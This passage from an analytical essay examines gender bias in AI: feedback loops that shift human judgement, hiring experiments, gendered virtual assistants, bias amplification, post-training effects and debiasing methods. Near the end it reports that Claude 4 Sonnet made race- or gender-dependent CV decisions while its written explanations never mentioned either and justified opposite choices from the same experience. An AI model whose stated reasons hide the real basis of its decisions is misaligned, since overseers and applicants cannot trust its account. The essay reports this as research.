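### Learning from a biased program

People can also pick up a bias by working with a program. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in experiments with 1,401 participants in all, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In one task, people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy overall. They leaned slightly towards "sad", and a program trained on their answers leaned further that way. New participants who worked with the program then became more inclined to answer "sad".

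The bias grew significantly more when people interacted with the AI than when they interacted with other people. Glickman and Sharot attribute this both to the AI exaggerating the bias it had learned and to people responding differently to an AI's judgement than to a person's. Participants often did not realise how much the AI had influenced them.

The experiment with sad faces didn't involve gender, but another used Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, most of whom were white men. After seeing them, participants were more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager. Because the pictures were skewed by race as well as gender, the experiment can't show how much of the change concerned gender alone.

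### Recruiters who see the machine's score

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision, but this protects applicants only if that person is willing to overrule the software. In 2025 Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. The experiment varied race and not gender, so it doesn't show whether screeners would also follow a gender bias.

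*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026), an April discussion paper from IZA, a network of labour economists, provides some evidence on gender. In the experiment, 1,191 people in the United Kingdom added two-digit numbers for a minute at a time, then wrote a short application for an imaginary job doing the same thing. Other participants, acting as employers, scored the applications from 1 to 10, and so did GPT-4o. The employers then saw GPT-4o's scores and could revise their own.

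| Average score | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Employers alone | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o alone | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Employers who had seen GPT-4o's scores | 6.5 | 6.0 |

These averages combine groups that the paper reports separately. The employers had scored women and men alike, but after seeing the machine's scores, which favoured women, they favoured women too, by a gap about two fifths as large as the machine's.

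The gap in GPT-4o's scores may not be bias, because women and men wrote their own applications and only half of the evaluations included the applicant's gender. The paper also reports significance tests for some of the comparisons behind the gap that are surprisingly weak (p of about 0.09) given the gap's size and the number of applicants, so the exact averages deserve some caution. How the employers used the scores matters more here, because they would presumably have followed a gap in favour of men too.

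A machine's advice can also reduce human bias. Irlenbusch and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci of recruitment in the technology industry. Human evaluators who could see the applicants' names scored women lower than men, but the gap closed when they also saw an AI's scores.

### Who applies when a machine decides

The IZA experiment was designed mainly to test whether evaluation by a language model puts people off applying. Participants who applied got £16 if their application ranked first of four and nothing otherwise, while those who stayed out got £4 for certain. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would apply if they had more than a one in four chance of coming first. Each participant decided four times, once for each scoring method.

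| Who sets the final score | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| Employer, advised by GPT-4o | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o, advised by employer | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Replacing the employer with GPT-4o cut applications by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that AI deters women more, but their data support this only weakly. They report a test of each fall but no test of the difference between the two. Judging by the p-values for the falls (0.010 and 0.048), the 1.4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

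They also say in the paper's summary that "non-competitive" women, meaning those who had turned down a winner-takes-all payment for the sums, apply least often. But when GPT-4o decided alone, 19.2% of these women applied, compared with 15.8% of non-competitive men, and the men's rate had fallen slightly further. It is safer to conclude that being judged by a language model discourages some people of both sexes.

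Women and men differed more clearly in the accuracy of the beliefs behind these decisions. Non-competitive women and men both expected an average score of 5.9 from GPT-4o, but the women got 6.2 and the men got 4.9. Some of the women therefore passed up a contest in which they had better prospects than they thought. Telling candidates that the evaluator would know their gender did not significantly change whether they applied.

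Avery's study found the opposite effect. Women who expected an AI to assess them thought it would be more objective than a person, and the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled women's share of the top applicants. The applicants were seeking real technology jobs rather than doing arithmetic for £16, although Irlenbusch and colleagues point out that they may have been responding to what the use of AI suggested about the employer. Either way, a hiring system can change who gets a job before it scores anyone, even if its scores are fair.

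### Johan and Johanna

People also bring their own ideas about gender to AI systems. In October 2026, researchers at the University of Limerick published an experiment in which 189 people did office tasks in virtual reality with several AI assistants, all running on the same language model. One was an ordinary text chatbot, one was a desk robot with no face, and one looked like a person and sat beside the participant. *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d'argent en moins* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the humanlike assistant appeared as a man called Johan for 93 participants and as a woman called Johanna for 96.

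In a study that Tilo (2026) reports in *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds*, participants divided real money between themselves and an AI assistant named Johanna or Johan. Johanna received 10.25% less than Johan, and both women and men gave her less. Participants did not trust her significantly less or give her significantly less credit for the work.

The 10.25% figure probably understates the gap. Loupia reports that participants had 4 Swiss francs to divide and gave Johanna 42 centimes less than Johan on average. If 42 centimes were 10.25% of what Johan got, he would have received about 4.10 francs, more than the whole pot. The percentage therefore seems to refer to the pot rather than to Johan's share. If Johan received half the pot, for example, Johanna's share would have been about 21% smaller than his.

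It is less clear that gender caused the gap. The experiment compared one male figure with one female figure, which may have differed in other ways, such as how well the designers drew them. Participants found Johanna less human-like than Johan. They also gave the human-like assistants more money than the desk robot, so Johanna may have received less partly because she looked more artificial. Or people may see women as less typical human beings, which is close to Adam's complaint. An experiment with a dozen faces of each sex could help separate these explanations.

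In interviews, participants said they had no preference for male or female assistants, but their behaviour differed from what they said. GPT-4 was similarly inconsistent when it rejected sexist statements but gave Ben the management workshop. Landymore (2026), in *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*, adds that people trusted the human-like assistants more than the chatbot and the robot, so companies have a commercial reason to make their products look human, and often to give them a gender too.

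In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi et al. (2025) ran a related experiment using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can gain by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They varied whether people thought their partner was a human or an AI, and which gender label the partner had. People exploited partners labelled female more when they believed the partner was an AI than when they believed it was a woman, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI*. This is a useful check on the Limerick result because the experiment used labels, so a badly drawn face could not have affected how people played.

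Both experiments show that people apply gender bias to machines, but no woman lost money in either one. They don't show whether doing so makes people treat women worse afterwards, which is the question UNESCO raised about voice assistants. To test that, researchers would have to give some people a female assistant and others a male one for several months, then compare how they treat their colleagues.

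### Emily and James

People may also judge a woman more harshly than a man for using AI. Pringle's *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman* (May 2026) describes a test by Zehra Chatoo, a former Meta strategist who founded the British think tank Code For Good Now. Chatoo had an AI write one CV and showed it to 1,000 British adults in two groups, one under the name Emily Clarke and the other under James Clarke. Both groups knew that AI had helped to write it. Reviewers were 22% more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness than James's, and twice as likely to doubt her competence.

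The test did not include a pair of CVs that reviewers believed Emily and James had written themselves, so it is unclear whether the reviewers penalised Emily for using AI or would have marked her down anyway. The relative figures are also hard to interpret because Pringle gives no starting figure. "22% more likely" could mean a rise from 50% to 61% or from 5% to 6.1%. The reviewers were members of the public, not recruiters, and the test used only one name for each sex.

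The most striking result is that 3.5 times as many young men called Emily's CV weak as called James's weak, but it comes from a fraction of the sample. Chatoo's organisation also wants to promote the message that harsher judgement discourages women from using AI. That may be true, but this test measured the judgement, not its effect on women.

### The feedback loop, link by link

Many accounts of AI bias describe a loop in which an unequal society produces biased systems, these systems make people more biased, and that bias keeps society unequal and supplies biased data for the next system. Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest such a cycle based on their results. Each step needs its own evidence, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

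| Link | Evidence | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal society to biased output | Searches for "person" in 52 countries; a century of word embeddings | Correlations only |
| Biased output to beliefs | Experiments with image search and generated pictures | Tested, mostly within minutes |
| Beliefs to decisions | Invented hiring choices | Tested once participants had seen the pictures, with no real jobs |
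| Decisions to a more unequal society | None from these experiments | Assumed |
| People's biased judgements to the next system | Glickman and Sharot's program for judging faces | Tested in the laboratory, but not for gender |

The gap in evidence for the fourth link matters most to Adam's argument. To test that link, researchers would need to follow employers who use different systems and compare whom they hire and promote and how much they pay them. The last link is also less well supported than it looks, because Glickman and Sharot trained a program directly on people's answers, whereas a company building a large language model filters its data and then changes the model's behaviour in post-training. The simulated recommendation loops described earlier show what would follow if every link held, but they don't test whether the links hold.

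Even a complete loop need not grow without limit. Suppose search results start out showing 10 percentage points too many men. Let r be the number of points by which men's share of the workforce rises for each extra point in the results, and suppose the results then rise by as much as the workforce did. The excess becomes

10 + 10r + 10r² + … = 10 / (1 − r), if r is less than 1.

If hiring followed pictures as weakly as people's estimates did in Kay's experiment, r would be about 0.07 and the excess would grow from 10 points to only 10.8. In the experiment with perukers, changing the pictures by 40 points changed hiring choices by about 25. If real hiring responded that strongly, r would be about 0.62 and the excess would reach 26 points. The loop's effect therefore depends heavily on whether real recruiters respond more like people estimating the number of women in a familiar job or like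 people hiring for an unfamiliar one.

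## Where the bias comes from, and whether it can be removed

To find out why a system treats women and men differently, researchers can change a suspected cause and measure the bias again. They have tried this with programmers, training data and the numbers inside models. Some causes lie outside the system, such as the advertising prices that kept many women from seeing a careers advert.

### The programmers

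*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that bears directly on Adam's claim about builders. About 400 machine-learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. Most were on a university bootcamp and did the task as graded homework, while 60 were freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew from an international survey of adult skills.

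The researchers randomly assigned engineers to four groups. One group got data from a representative sample of people, and the other three got data with a realistic flaw, an unrepresentative sample. Of those three, one got no help, one got a short reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder plus a jargon-free guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples. To test the finished programs for gender bias, the researchers entered the same person twice, once as a woman and once as a man.

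The biased predictions came mostly from the biased data. Engineers with better data worked longer and responded more to incentives, and this extra effort accounted for about a third of the benefit of better data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

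Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women wrote less biased programs than men, or that engineers who showed less bias on an Implicit Association Test wrote less biased programs than other engineers. Only 29% of the engineers were women, so the study could have missed a small difference between men and women. But it doesn't support the idea that hiring more women would by itself make a company's predictions fairer.

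The programmers' gender did affect which mistakes their programs made. Two men's errors were more likely to resemble each other, and averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's. The reason is simple arithmetic. If each program's errors have variance σ² and the errors of two programs have correlation ρ, then

variance of the averaged error = σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

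Averaging halves the variance when errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but removes only a tenth of it when their correlation is 0.8. This result suggests that male builders, such as Cyc's, may share blind spots, at least in a narrow task.

The task was narrow because the researchers chose what to predict, supplied the data and decided what counted as a good prediction. In a company, the builders make those choices, and much of what Adam disliked about Cyc and Soar came from such choices. The experiment shows that flawed data does more harm than the person who programs with it, but it doesn't show whether a different team would have collected better data.

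### Why a model can exaggerate its data

Biased data explains why a model reproduces an imbalance, but the output is sometimes more lopsided than the data. Suppose 66 of every 100 people cooking in a set of photographs are women, and a model has to guess a cook's gender without any other clue. If it answers "woman" at random for a share q of the cooks, then

share correct = 0.66q + 0.34(1 − q) = 0.34 + 0.32q.

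If 66% of the cooks in a dataset are women, a model that has to guess a cook's gender is most accurate when it always answers "woman". It is then right 66% of the time, compared with about 55% if it answers "woman" at random 66% of the time. Training that rewards only accuracy can therefore turn a 66% majority in the data into 100% of the model's answers, although not all the cooks in the data are women.

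Photographs usually contain other clues, so the real effect is smaller. Zhao and colleagues were the first to measure it, in 2017. Training on such photographs led their model to label 84% of cooks as women. A model would produce that figure if it correctly identified the cook's gender in 47% of the photographs and guessed "woman" in the rest, though the researchers did not break down the errors this way.

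Across 212 activities, the majority gender's share was on average 5 percentage points higher in the model's labels than in the training data. For activities in which one gender already had more than 70%, the increase was 7.2 points. Men, for example, were 87.8% of the people tuning something in the training data and 100% in the model's labels. If the model had simply guessed the majority gender every time, larger majorities would have grown less, because they have less room to grow. They may have grown more because most clues to a person's gender are weak. To label a cook as a man, the model needs evidence strong enough to outweigh odds of about two to one in favour of a woman. If the odds are nine to one, it needs much stronger evidence and will mislabel more of the minority.

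Zhao and colleagues then changed only the last step, in which the model turns its scores into labels. Their method checks the labels for a whole batch of photographs. If an activity has too few men compared with the training data, the method gradually raises the score for "man" until enough borderline labels change. This reduced amplification by 40.5% for activities and by 47.5% in a separate test on objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Since the training data stayed the same, the way the model chose its labels must have caused part of the amplification. More than half of the amplification remained, and removing the rest would only have returned the labels to the two-to-one imbalance among the cooks in the original photographs.

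### Post-training and the preference for women

Many language models favoured women in hiring experiments. Amplification does not easily explain this, because it would normally strengthen the stereotypes in a model's training text. The usual explanation is post-training. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found a slight preference for women and suggested, only as a hypothesis, that attempts to correct bias during post-training had caused it. To test this, researchers need the same model before and after post-training, but companies rarely release the earlier versions of their best models.

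The Allen Institute for AI releases its open model OLMo 3 at every stage of training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, from October 2026, used four stages of the 7-billion-parameter version to write 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, with prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. The table compares the odds of a female character at each later stage with the odds in the base model.

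| Model after training on | Odds compared with base model | What a 50% chance would become |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 times | 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 times | 73% |
| Tasks with automatically checkable answers | 3.14 times | 76% |

This is the best direct evidence that post-training can shift a model towards women, though the base model already leaned that way. In nearly all of the 84 occupations from which the researchers chose their 15, it made a larger share of characters female than the share of women in US labour statistics. Some of the large first jump may be due to the base model's prompt, which was worded differently because a base model can only continue a text. The margins of error for the three later stages overlap a good deal, so the steady rise after that jump may be partly chance.

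The stereotypes survived. The odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. The OLMo paper cites a 2025 study whose title begins *More women, same stereotypes*, and that phrase would describe this result well too.

It is also unclear what in post-training caused the shift. The example answers contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and when they mentioned the 15 occupations, they mostly linked them to men. A model that just copied these examples would not have moved so far towards women.

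Writing more stories about women is also different from rating women more highly. In a second set of stories, the prompt stated the worker's gender. Post-training made portrayals of both women and men less favourable, but the drop was smaller for women. This setup is closer to hiring, though the model was still writing fiction and not judging anyone.

Other models moved in a similar direction. Su and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B strongly associated every kind of place with men before post-training, and some places with women afterwards. For *Harsher on Male?*, a study of moral judgement, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 accounts of bad behaviour, each told by the person responsible. In one, the narrator spends the money for a couple's beekeeping supplies on something else. Each account had one version narrated by a man and one by a woman.

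Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, were harsher on male writers. In accounts of conflicts between couples, they blamed the writer entirely 23 percentage points more often when the writer was a man than when the writer was a woman. Changing the writer's gender in these accounts also changed the partner's, so the models may have been reacting to a man mistreating a woman. In accounts of public conflicts, where only the writer's gender changed, the gap was about 6 points. Si and colleagues then compared versions of the small model Qwen3 4B and found that the post-trained ones were often harsher on men than the base model.

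Some evidence points the other way. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared how much expertise models showed when a prompt described people from different groups. Post-training raised scores overall but barely changed how the groups ranked.

Reward models provide a second piece of evidence. They learn from people's judgements of answers and then score a language model's answers during post-training, so if human raters consistently preferred answers that favoured women, reward models should share that preference. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models and found that their gender biases had no common direction, even though the models had learned from partly overlapping sets of judgements. The model with the least gender bias on sentences from Winogender had the strongest preference for stereotypes on another benchmark, so which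 model counted as less biased depended on the test.

Bolzoni and Capraro report that Fulgu and Capraro blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback for the pattern they found in older GPT models. But the ten newer models in the 2026 study were all post-trained, and they lean in different directions when they guess a child's gender, so post-training in general explains very little. One company's post-training may well explain its model's preference, as it seems to in part for OLMo 3. None of these before-and-after comparisons tested hiring, so Gaebler's hypothesis remains plausible but unproven.

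### Taking gender out of word embeddings

If gender bias has a definite place among a model's numbers, developers might be able to delete it there. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried this with word embeddings. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and subtracted the numbers for one word from those for the other. They then calculated the direction that the ten differences had most in common, which they called the gender direction, g. For each word that ought to be neutral, they removed the part lying along that direction:

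new w = w − (w · g)g.

Here w · g means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Suppose each word has only two numbers, the first representing gender, and "nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8). Removing the gender part leaves (0, 0.8), and restoring the original length gives (0, 1). If "she" is at (1, 0) and "he" is at (−1, 0), "nurse" is now equally far from both.

The method leaves words such as "mother" and "queen" unchanged because they are gendered by definition. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to each. This can erase a real difference in meaning, since "grandfather" is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", and "grandmother" is not used that way.

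The method removes the gender component from every neutral word, so it works perfectly by its own measure. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this measure misses most of the problem. After the correction, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Words that had leaned towards women remain clustered together, as do words that had leaned towards men.

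Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half of them female and half male, and had a program sort the corrected words into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the words' original gender with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the correction. They also trained a program on 1,000 corrected words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified their original gender 88.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second correction method, which built the embedding differently from the start, hid the bias less well on this test, with the program identifying the original gender 96.5% of the time.

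Part of this similarity is legitimate. Nurses and caregivers do related work, and an embedding that separated the two words to hide their gender associations would represent English less accurately. Bolukbasi and colleagues had pointed out that gender is hard to separate from ordinary meaning. But a program that screens CVs can use the remaining pattern whatever its origin. It could learn to mark down words typical of women's CVs without using the gender direction. Amazon's engineers feared their tool would do something similar.

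Removing gender from the text itself runs into the same difficulty. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) took 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology programme and replaced the names, pronouns and other openly gendered words. Models could still predict the applicant's gender with up to 68% accuracy. That figure means little by itself, because 69% of the letters were for men, so always guessing "man" would have done as well. The researchers therefore put more weight on a measure that counts women and men equally, and they report that prediction remained better than chance. This was true even after they removed further telltale words, such as "emotional" and "humanitarian", which were typical of letters for women.

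### Editing a model while it works

A modern language model does not keep one fixed list of numbers per word. It computes new lists for every word at each of its many layers, depending on the surrounding text. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied the projection idea to these lists. At each layer, they averaged the numbers for texts about men and for texts about women, and used the difference to find a gender direction, u. They did the same for race. While the model reads a CV, their edit moves every list v to the midpoint, b, between the two averages:

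new v = v − (v · u − b)u.

If texts about men average 4 along this direction and texts about women average 2, every applicant's value is set to 3. Karvonen and Marks first tried setting the value to zero, as Bolukbasi did, but this left some models unable to give a valid answer.

They tested the edit on four open models (Gemma 2 27B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Mistral Small 24B) by changing the names and pronouns on real IT CVs and asking whether to interview the candidate. An instruction not to discriminate prevented bias when the prompt was simple, but it failed once the prompt included realistic details such as Meta's description of its company culture. The models then favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones. Across the study, which also covered commercial models, the gaps reached 12 percentage points and were generally smaller for gender than for race. In the four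 open models, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all.

Karvonen and Marks had suspected that Meta's remarks about diversity were encouraging the preference, but deleting those remarks did little to reduce it in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Changing the open models' internal representations of gender and race did close the gap, so those models must have been using those representations in their decisions.

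The commercial models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet gave different decisions on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. It recommended interviewing Tamika Williams, with the explanation that her skills from government work would transfer to a technology company. Its explanation for rejecting Todd Baker, who had the same CV, was partly that his experience was mainly in government and the military.

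The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point for Gemma 2 and Mistral, but by 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma 3. In the realistic test, it also raised the share of candidates Gemma 3 accepted from 53.5% to 67%. Removing a gap of 12 points or less should not require so large an increase, so the edit probably changed how readily the model accepts candidates in general, as well as its bias.

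Gonen and Goldberg's objection may still apply, since Karvonen and Marks measured the models' decisions and not whether gender could be recovered from the edited numbers. Applicants, however, care about the decision. It is also somewhat encouraging that the edit reduced racial bias when the only clue was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the race direction using much more obvious signals. But an employer who buys access to a commercial model cannot make such an edit, because it requires control of the model's internal calculations.

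### When ignoring gender is the mistake

In February 2024, Google suspended image generation of people in its Gemini chatbot after it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Google had adjusted the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The episode mainly concerned race, but a rule that made half the people in every picture women would similarly misrepresent the first US Congress, whose members were all men.

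Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, see Google's mistake as a symptom of a wider problem. Most fairness tests, including 32 of the 37 earlier benchmarks they reviewed, reward a model for treating every group alike. Yet compulsory military service in the United States applies only to men, and a model that denies this is wrong. Wang and colleagues mention that Claude described military fitness requirements as the same for both sexes.

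They therefore wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require the model to distinguish between groups and half of which require it not to. Some are factual, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. Others depend on values, such as whether one group should get extra help to enter an occupation. The researchers use two scores:

difference awareness = differences correctly identified / questions with a real difference

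contextual awareness = differences correctly identified / (differences correctly identified + differences wrongly claimed where there is none)

If a model correctly identifies 600 of 1,000 real differences and claims a difference in 200 cases where there is none, its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always treated groups alike would score zero for difference awareness but do very well on most older tests.

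Wang and colleagues tested ten models between September and December 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on the older tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made its results worse. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

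People who oppose affirmative action will reject some of the "correct" answers to the questions about values. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the sets of questions that suit their purpose. The factual questions are harder to dismiss. The scores also combine gender with race, religion and other characteristics, so they do not show how well the models handle differences between women and men.

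The argument resembles Adam and Furnival's complaint that British sex discrimination law made men's lives the standard. A rule that ignores gender can sound neutral and still suit one sex better. But most people want a program that screens CVs to ignore gender, so a model has to ignore it in some tasks and not in others. Karvonen and Marks's edit could help, because a company could switch it on only for hiring. A general instruction is less promising, because when Wang and colleagues told models to give more attention to group differences, the models identified more real differences but also produced more false ones.
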